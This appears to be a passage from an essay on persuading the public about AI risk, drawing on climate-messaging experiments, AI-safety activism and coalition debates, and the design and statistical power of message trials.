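Johanna asks readers to interpret the results cautiously. This was her first study of the kind, and she had a summer to write it. She says she tested too many things without robust hypotheses and struggled to choose the statistical analysis. When a researcher makes many comparisons, some will look significant by chance.

Research on other subjects gives some support to her account. Rode and Ditto (2021) cite a 2015 meta-analysis by Tannenbaum and co-authors, which found that frightening messages reliably change attitudes, especially when they come with information about what would help. The mixed article sounds closest to that combination, yet it didn't come first on any of Johanna's outcomes. This may not be a fair test, though, because an article can end hopefully without telling readers what they could do.

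### When support and effort part ways

Johanna's experiment didn't require participants to do anything after reading, but Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) asked for some effort in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*. They randomly assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to one of 11 messages or exercises that experts had proposed, or to a control group that read a passage from *Great Expectations*. Afterwards participants rated their beliefs and support for climate policies, and said whether they would share a fact about food and emissions on social media.

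The last task was deliberately tedious. Participants searched pages of numbers for those with an even first digit and an odd second digit. The researchers paid for a real tree for each page a participant finished, up to eight.

| Outcome | Most effective message | Difference from the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in climate change, scale 0–100 | Making the problem feel closer | +2.3 points |
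| Support for climate policy, scale 0–100 | Writing a letter for a child to read in the future | +2.6 points |
| Willingness to share the fact | "Doom and gloom" about the consequences | +12.1% |
| Pages finished in the tree task, 0–8 | None | No message raised it, and several lowered it |

For each of the first three outcomes, the message that did best also reduced tree planting. A campaigner who judged the gloomy message by how many people were willing to share the fact would have considered it very successful.

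Vlasceanu and colleagues offer a simple explanation that may well be right. The messages that reduced planting also took the longest, so people may have run out of patience. In an exploratory analysis that adjusted for time, five other messages appeared to increase planting. Alternatively, a vivid account of the danger may have made planting a few trees seem pointless. The task was also poorly suited to detecting improvement, because 53% of the control group finished all eight pages and couldn't have scored higher, but that can't explain why some messages lowered the score.

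People who supported climate policy more strongly also planted more trees, under every message and in the control group. Yet writing the letter raised support and lowered planting, so the correlation would have misled anyone planning a campaign into expecting that raising support would raise effort.

The results for sceptics matter most for AI. The gloomy message seemed to reduce support for climate policy among people with low or moderate belief in climate change. Vlasceanu and colleagues hadn't asked what people believed beforehand, so they estimated it. The average participant scored 85.7 out of 100 on belief. Far fewer people are convinced that AI could cause extinction, so people who hear that warning may respond more like the climate sceptics than like the average participant. However, Johanna's fear article raised support for regulating AI among ordinary Americans. The fear article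 may have worked better because many people have barely considered the warnings about AI, whereas climate sceptics have often heard the warnings about climate change and rejected them.

Two later American trials tested which messages would make people more active. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* (Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that divided 7,624 adults among 17 exercises and a control group. Six of the exercises made people more inclined to do things such as drive less, donate or volunteer, and all six had them think about the future. In the most effective, people imagined living through a bad future that climate action could have prevented, and in the second most effective, they wrote a letter to a child.

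Telling participants how much each action cuts emissions made them rate its impact higher but didn't make them more inclined to do it. Sinclair and colleagues measured only intentions, which may not predict what people do. Writing the letter raised intentions in their trial, but in the 63-country trial, people who wrote one planted fewer trees.

Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues (2026) came closer to measuring political action in *A megastudy of behavioral interventions*. They tested 17 messages on 31,324 Americans and recorded public, political and financial advocacy. Some of this consisted of promises, such as to attend a demonstration, but participants could also write a letter to their representative, which the researchers delivered.

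The most consistently effective message described successful campaigns, including one by the Sunrise Movement, a climate activist group, and told people that taking part would make them happier and help them form deep connections with others. It raised advocacy by up to 10 percentage points. Appeals to keep America's natural places pure and sacred were also among the most effective, and had positive effects even among Republicans.

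This result is compatible with that of the trial by Sinclair and colleagues, because the two messages gave people different reasons to expect success. A figure for the emissions saved by a vegan meal implies that the meal helps if enough other people eat one too, whereas a story about a successful campaign shows that other people joined and won. However, Goldwert and colleagues combined the story with a promise of happiness, which may account for part of the result.

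For AI, this suggests telling Theusch about people like him who got a rule changed, and then asking him to do something specific. That is a better answer to "I really don't have anything I can do" than another account of the danger. The story has to be true, and the rule has to be relevant to the danger in question. Campaigners against data centers have many local victories to point to, while those who warn of extinction have fewer.

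### Acting without accepting the risk

These trials mostly involved people who already believed in climate change. In *Promoting pro-environmental action in climate change deniers* (2012), Bain, Hornsey and colleagues asked whether people who didn't believe in it might act anyway. Among 155 deniers, those who thought climate action would make people more considerate, or would bring economic and technological development, intended to do more for the environment. In an experiment with 347 people, describing climate action in either of these ways produced stronger intentions than describing it as a way to avoid climate risks.

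Thomas Bernauer and Liam McGrath reported in 2016 that simple reframing did little to raise public support for climate policy. This can be reconciled with the finding about the 155 deniers, who were describing benefits they already believed in. Such a belief can influence someone for years, whereas a sentence read once in a survey has much less influence, particularly on people who have heard the rival arguments many times. The experiment by Bain and colleagues does suggest that a sentence can help, but it measured intentions immediately after people read it. Together, the studies suggest that a side benefit can motivate people who reject the main reason for a policy, provided they are convinced the benefit is real.

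*How the co-benefits of addressing climate change can motivate action* distinguishes practical side benefits, such as less pollution and disease or more economic development, from effects on a community's character, such as making people kinder. Rules for AI could have both kinds of benefit. Testing before release might catch a chatbot that encourages self-harm as well as a system that evades its operators. A rule that keeps a person responsible for important decisions might appeal to someone who just dislikes arguing with machines.

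So people needn't accept the future risk before they act. The Engagious participants are further evidence of this, since they supported several AI policies whether or not they feared a catastrophe. But someone who acts for a side benefit, such as safer chatbots, has no reason to continue once they have it.

### What people have done about AI

Americans have taken far more political action over data centers than over extinction. By one count, voters opposed the industry on nearly every local data center measure in the midterms. These votes are the clearest policy result because they can bind local authorities. Local resistance can delay a project even without a vote. Goldwert and colleagues cite research in which more than a quarter of the fossil fuel projects that met social resistance were canceled, suspended or delayed, though some might have run into trouble anyway.

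Protests about the dangers of advanced AI have been much smaller. In March 2026 protesters gathered outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco for a rally called Stop the AI Race. AI-generated coverage showed a dense crowd and a banner about saving jobs. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, the real attendance was between a few dozen and a couple of hundred, mostly men and nearly all white. Nate Soares, who gave the talk at Harvard, also spoke at the rally. One demand was that chief executives commit to pausing AI development if everyone else does.

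Comparing turnout at a rally with the number of votes in an election would be unfair, since voting is easier and the measure is already on the ballot paper. The difference in what people could achieve is more revealing. Neighbours of a proposed data center can vote on whether it goes ahead, whereas the people outside Anthropic were asking for a promise that would take effect only if rival companies made the same one. Even someone convinced of the danger might doubt that joining them would help.

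A few people have turned to violence. On 10 April someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. He had written online about existential risk from AI and had reportedly posted 34 messages in a public chat group run by PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to AI development. PauseAI condemned the attack and all violence. Within 48 hours police arrested two more people over shots fired at the same house, then released them while the investigation continued. The two reportedly had no connection with the first man.

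Critics of extinction warnings could cite the first attack as evidence that such warnings are dangerous. A person who believes a company is about to kill everyone may decide that almost anything is justified to stop it. Transformer answers that decades of climate activism, including warnings about survival, haven't produced the violence one would expect if such messages reliably radicalised people. It argues that political organising gives angry people something better to do. That is plausible, but one attack can't settle it. Communicators still have good reason to tell people what they can lawfully do about the danger when they describe it.

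### A broad coalition or a narrow message

People who want a larger movement disagree about whether it should focus on extinction or join forces with people who worry about jobs, children, surveillance and data centers. Alex McCoy, who works on coalitions with the left at the advocacy group Humans First, favours joining forces. He told Transformer that Congress will legislate on AI and that the organised groups that take part will shape the law. The industry has far more money than its critics. Leading the Future, a network of political committees that supports AI, has reported raising more than $75 million and claims to have raised $140 million. McCoy thinks campaigners can match this only by allying with large groups of people, and that the people AI already harms will fight hardest.

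John Sherman, a former television producer who now runs the AI Risk Network, worries mainly about extinction, but he wants campaigners to take "side roads" and approach people who are concerned about their children or a local data center. He also wants them to recruit ordinary people who can talk to their own communities. He aims more to persuade people "that they can make a difference" than to prove that superintelligence is dangerous. The climate trial by Goldwert and colleagues offers some support for that emphasis.

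The commentator Anton Leicht opposes building a popular movement altogether. He fears that a coalition built around everybody's concerns would end up neglecting the risk of extinction, and that popular proposals, such as halting data centers or passing child safety laws, don't necessarily make good policy. He also thinks a badly run movement could damage the two main assets of people who warn about AI, which are the credibility of their experts and the public's vague support for regulation.

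Sherman's career shows that the worry about credibility is reasonable. The Center for AI Safety hired him to lead its public engagement. It parted ways with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced of him telling podcast listeners that the proper reaction to the AI race was to go to the laboratories and burn them down. He said he regretted the wording and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut down the companies' work.

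But experts working in private have a credibility problem too. In a survey about two years earlier, 17 prominent AI safety specialists most often complained that their own field was too insular and its arguments too theoretical. One of them, Daniel Filan, remarked that people would be suspicious if the three biggest oil companies had all been founded by people very worried about climate change. Leicht admits there is a huge gap in understanding between insiders and everyone else, and says he has no solution.

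Part of the disagreement is about whether the different concerns have a common cause, as McCoy thinks they do. He describes lost jobs, surveillance and data centers as symptoms of the enormous power held by a few unaccountable investors and executives, and he thinks that people who fear extinction are fighting the same problem. He is partly right, since stronger outside control of AI companies would help with most of these concerns. But a democratically accountable developer could still lose control of its system. A coalition united by dislike of billionaires might also be content with a powerful AI run by a government, which could be just as hard to switch off.

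History doesn't decide the matter either. Trippenbach and colleagues, who want to start from everyday harms, cite research crediting nearly 300 American interest groups with a measurable effect on policy since 1945, but a list of successes doesn't show how many groups tried and failed. They also discuss *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that seems to favour the narrow message, because it raised public concern about an extinction-scale threat without first talking about jobs. They reply that the threat was already familiar, since people had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many remembered the bombing of the Second World War. If they are right, a warning about AI may need events that people can picture more than it needs a coalition. The Hugging Face break-in, though far less destructive than Hiroshima, is such an event.

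The risk Leicht describes would arise when the coalition has to negotiate. Suppose a bill combines age limits for chatbots with safety tests for the most powerful systems, and legislators offer to pass it without the tests. A parents' group might sensibly accept. Campaigners who joined mainly to prevent extinction would want to refuse, but their refusal would have little effect if nearly all the coalition's supporters had come for the age limits. They would have more say if they brought their own supporters who understood what the tests were for. If they stayed out of the coalition to keep their message narrow, they might have no say at all. Before joining, these campaigners can ask their potential partners which parts of the bill the partners would give up first.

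## Testing whether a message worked

Many campaigns let people with long experience of writing political messages decide what to say, but these people are poor at predicting which messages will work.

### Predicting which messages persuade

*Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public* (Broockman, Kalla and colleagues, 2024) measured the effects of 172 messages on 21 political issues, such as legalising marijuana and cancelling student debt. The researchers randomly assigned 23,167 people either to read messages on three issues or to a control group that read none (Yale University, *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade*, 2024). They also asked 1,524 political practitioners, 91% of whom were directly involved in developing messages, and 21,247 members of the public to predict the effects. Both groups did barely better than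 chance, and the public also expected the messages to be more powerful than they were. Once the researchers allowed for that exaggeration, the practitioners did not predict meaningfully better than the public, and neither experience nor expertise in the issue helped.

Prediction may be hard because messages differ so little. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed 146 experiments that Democratic and other left-leaning campaigns ran in 2018 and 2020 through Swayable, a company that tests advertisements. More than 500,000 people watched either one of 617 campaign videos or an unrelated public service announcement, then answered questions about the candidates. The average video moved voting intentions by 2.3 percentage points in 2018. In 2020 the average was 0.8 points in the presidential race and 1.2 points in other races. The standard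 deviation of the videos' true effects was about half the average effect, so a good video could easily be 50% better than an average one, but in 2020 that was a difference of only about half a point.

Research assistants recorded features of each video that campaigners and academics think matter, such as its tone, use of facts, speaker and the emotions it appealed to. Only one of 39 checks found that a feature had a consistent effect across elections. Pushier videos made people like the candidate more in both sets of 2020 races, but did not reliably change votes. Some of the researchers have a financial interest in Swayable, and the conclusion that campaigns should run experiments suits the company. But they analysed every experiment that met their criteria, so campaigns could not hide their failures.

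If what works changes between one election and the next, a message about AI that did well in 2025 may do badly a year later.

Judgement can sometimes help predict whether a message will work. In *Politicizing mask-wearing*, 1,034 academics, behavioural science practitioners and laypeople predicted the effects of seven messages about wearing masks. The academics and practitioners were more accurate than the laypeople, but every group overestimated the effects.

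People also misjudge how sceptics will react. In *Divergence between predicted and actual perception of climate information* (Tohidi, Balietti and colleagues, 2025), 795 Americans predicted how 60 news articles would affect people who doubt climate change. Climate advocates expected almost no effect, while sceptics expected the articles to harden other sceptics' views by about half a standard deviation. When the researchers then tested the articles in a randomised trial with 1,000 sceptics, the articles raised their belief that climate change is serious by 0.23 standard deviations.

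The forecasters also failed to predict which articles would do best, but this is weak evidence against them because each article had only about ten readers in the trial, so the final ranking was mostly chance. The more useful finding for AI campaigners is that they may be too pessimistic if they assume people like Theusch can't be persuaded.

### A trial of the main approaches

The trial by Tohidi and colleagues is a good model for a trial about AI. Researchers would recruit people for what looks like a general opinion survey. They would ask whether most predictions about new technology are exaggerated and how likely AI is to cause human extinction, mixing these questions with unrelated ones. A few weeks later, they would invite back those who distrust technology forecasts and randomly assign them to groups.

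| Group | What its members read | Main comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Control | An article on an unrelated subject | None; it provides the baseline |
| Usual terms | A warning that "superintelligence" poses an "existential risk" | Control group |
| New terms | The same warning about "AI far more capable than people" and "a disaster humanity never recovers from" | Usual terms |
| Existing beliefs | A warning that starts from lost jobs or from people misusing AI | Usual terms |
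| Step-by-step explanation | An account of how people could lose control of AI | Usual terms |

Including a group that reads the warning in the usual terms adds to the cost, but without it the trial couldn't test the new terms. If people who read the warning in new terms became more worried than people who read about gardening, the warning would have worked, but it might have worked just as well in the usual terms. Researchers also need to choose the control article's topic carefully. Tohidi and colleagues used an article about space exploration, which is harmless in a climate trial but could affect what people think about technology forecasts.

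Every text should be about 400 words long and end with the same claim and request. Otherwise the explanation might persuade more people only because it is longer, or the message about jobs might do so only because it makes a weaker claim. People who believe in an approach should write the texts for it, so that none does worse because its author made little effort.

Each approach also needs several texts. Suppose the texts raise agreement by 3 points on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, which is the same proportion as for the campaign videos. If two equally good approaches have one text each, the difference between the texts' effects has a standard deviation of about 2.1 points (1.5 × √2). Adding participants would make the estimate of that difference more precise but wouldn't make the difference smaller. With ten texts for each approach, the standard deviation of the difference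 between the two averages falls to about 0.7 points.

After reading, participants would again estimate the chance of extinction, then rank AI among other problems and say whether they support a specific policy, such as independent safety tests. Finally, they could sign a real petition for that policy, or a rival one against it. Tohidi and colleagues similarly let people donate part of their payment to an organisation for or against climate policies. Offering both options lets researchers see whether a message backfires.

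The petition matters because measuring opinions is a poor substitute for measuring action. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots could persuade British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament. It counted only people who went to a separate website, entered their name and email address, and completed the form. The conversations raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other.

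The versions of the conversation that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 versions in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight in the second. With so few versions, Hackenburg and colleagues could have missed a moderate correlation. But giving information about the issue, which was among the best ways to change attitudes, was the least effective of eight strategies for getting signatures.

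Attitudes changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who had. A trial restricted to sceptics may therefore change beliefs without producing many signatures. Similarly, Tohidi and colleagues found that their articles had no overall effect on support for climate policy, intended behaviour or donations. They suggest that the articles described the problem but gave little guidance on what to do. This is another reason to end every text about AI with a specific request.

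### How many people the trial needs

Researchers usually want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting an effect if it is as large as they expect. They also usually accept a 5% chance of reporting an effect when there is none. For a yes-or-no question, the number of people needed in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the share who agree in one group and p₂ the share in the other. The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% power. For a rise from 50% to 53%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.4991 ÷ 0.0009, or about 4,350 people.

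| Rise in agreement | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 50% to 52% | 9,800 |
| 50% to 53% | 4,350 |
| 50% to 55% | 1,560 |
| 50% to 60% | 385 |
| 50% to 69% | 100 |

Halving the difference a trial is designed to detect roughly quadruples the number of participants it needs, because the difference is squared in the sample-size formula. A five-group trial that could detect a 3-point rise would need about 21,750 participants. Practitioners told Hewitt and colleagues that testing an advertisement costs about $2.50 per person, so the trial would cost about $54,000, plus the cost of finding sceptics and contacting them again.

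Comparing two approaches takes even more people. If the explanation raised agreement to 55% and the message about jobs raised it to 53%, researchers would need about 9,750 people in each of those groups to detect the difference reliably.

A study with 100 people per group can reliably detect only very large effects, so a message may have worked even if the study finds no effect. When such a study does find an effect, it tends to overstate its size. Even with 500 people per group, a study would detect a true rise of 3 points only about 16% of the time. The measured difference would have to exceed 6 points to count as significant, so every significant result in the right direction would be at least double the true rise. Several tests of AI warnings had far fewer than 500 people per group.

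Researchers can manage with fewer people by using a scale, which usually gives more information than a yes-or-no question. An effect of 0.23 standard deviations, like the change in belief that Tohidi and colleagues found, takes only about 300 people per group to detect. Adjusting for each person's earlier answer roughly halves the number needed if the earlier and later answers have a correlation of 0.7.

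If two leaflets cost the same and one did slightly better in a fair test, a campaigner who must choose soon should probably use that one, even if the difference isn't statistically significant, because the test is still better than a guess. But he shouldn't claim on that evidence alone that its approach works better.

### Faults that can look like persuasion

| Fault | How it shows | What else could explain the result |
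|---|---|---|
| No control group | The study only compares answers before and after | News, or answering the same question twice |
| Participants guess the desired answer | Stated opinions change, but nothing that costs effort or money does | Politeness |
| Self-reported change | The question is "Did this make you more concerned?" | People who were already concerned say yes |
| Self-selected audience | Participants start out much more worried than the public | The message may work only on people who are already interested |
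| One text for a whole approach | The conclusion is about "hope" or "stories", but everyone in the group read the same article | Something else about that article |
| Many outcomes tested | A few results are significant and nobody named the main one in advance | Chance |

A study can have several of these faults. The Harvard event, for instance, had no control group and a self-selected audience.

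A control group is especially important in a trial among sceptics. Someone who gives an unusually sceptical answer one day will often give a milder one the next time, even without seeing a message. If researchers select people for very sceptical answers and test them again, the group will therefore seem to have become more worried. The same shift happens in the control group, so comparing the two groups cancels it out.

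It is hard to tell whether participants are just giving the answer they think researchers want. If their views shift after the message but shift back by a later survey, they may have been polite, or the message may have persuaded them only temporarily. A change that lasts for months is better evidence of persuasion, because few people would remember what a researcher wanted to hear. Researchers could also tell some participants, chosen at random, that they expect the message to fail. If those participants' views change as much as the others' do, politeness probably isn't the explanation.

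A related mistake is to ask people which message they find most compelling, as the Seismic Foundation's ranking did. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* notes that making people like a message more doesn't necessarily change their attitudes.

The more outcomes researchers test, the more likely it is that at least one will look significant by chance. If a message has no effect and they test 20 unrelated outcomes, the probability is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). In their contest between AI and human persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues calculated 318 estimates of how well individual humans did. Three appeared significantly better than the AI's average, but chance alone would produce about 16, so they were not evidence that anyone had beaten the AI.

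Repeating a test helps expose such flukes. *The effects of short messages encouraging prevention behaviors* reports that, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, a message about reciprocity seemed to make Americans more willing to take precautions. When the researchers tested it again about two weeks later, under nearly identical conditions, it did no better than a standard health message. They thought the earlier result might have been a false positive, though people's views could also have hardened in the meantime.

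People who leave a study early can also distort its results. If a frightening text makes the most sceptical readers close the survey, those who remain will be more worried on average, even if nobody has changed their mind. For most of the campaigns' experiments, Hewitt and colleagues had no complete record of who quit. A trial about AI should report how many people left each group, and researchers should be suspicious of the result if the numbers differ much.

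### How quickly persuasion fades

Most trials measure opinions within minutes of the message, and the change usually shrinks soon afterwards. *Repeated Messaging Increases the Durability of Political Persuasion* reports an experiment in which 2,588 people received either one or three messages about climate change. The extra messages didn't persuade people more, but they made the effect last longer. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in two of their studies of political conversations.

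| Study | What people received | Time since | Share of the effect remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Repeated Messaging Increases the Durability of Political Persuasion* | One message | One week | 32% |
| *Repeated Messaging Increases the Durability of Political Persuasion* | Three messages | One week | 83% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | A conversation with AI | One month | 36% to 42% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | A conversation with AI | 5 to 10 months | 14% |
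| Hackenburg and colleagues | A conversation with a person | 5 to 10 months | 5% |

After eight weeks, the advantage of three climate messages over one had disappeared, and only 6% to 8% of people remained persuaded. In the longest follow-up, the effect of talking to the AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of talking to a person had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The same research team had also persuaded people to donate to Save the Children, but about four and a half months later, those people were no longer detectably more generous when they had another chance to give.

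Feelings can fade just as quickly. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), a five-minute chat with a bot about how Republicans think made Democrats feel warmer towards Republicans, but most of the effect was gone within a week.

Some effects do last. The change in belief about conspiracy theories lasted two months, and the Miami voters' warmer feelings towards transgender people lasted three. Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018) found in *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion* that opinion articles shifted readers' views by about half a point on a seven-point scale, and the shift lasted at least a month.

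Coppock (2017), in *The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects*, suggested that such differences arise because a message that only reminds people of a familiar thought has a brief effect, while one that gives them a new consideration has a longer one. If he is right, the effect of a step-by-step explanation of AI risk should outlast that of a new term or a reminder about jobs, even if a trial that ended after ten minutes found all three equally effective.

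A message's effect may also depend on the listener's initial view. The Climate Advocacy Lab summarises a test of clean-energy messages in which the effect remained after a month only among people who were neutral at the start. Undecided people like Theusch may therefore be better prospects than firm opponents.

A trial about AI should contact people again after one month and after two, with surveys that appear unrelated to the first. This requires many more participants. If a 5-point effect shrinks to 2 points, detecting it takes about 9,800 people per group. If 30% don't answer the later survey, the researchers would have to start with 14,000 per group.

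A message's fading effect matters less when the campaigner wants a petition signed, because a signature given straight after the conversation still counts once the signer has forgotten the argument. But a vote may be months away, so a campaigner who persuades a sceptic in June will probably have to talk to them again in October.
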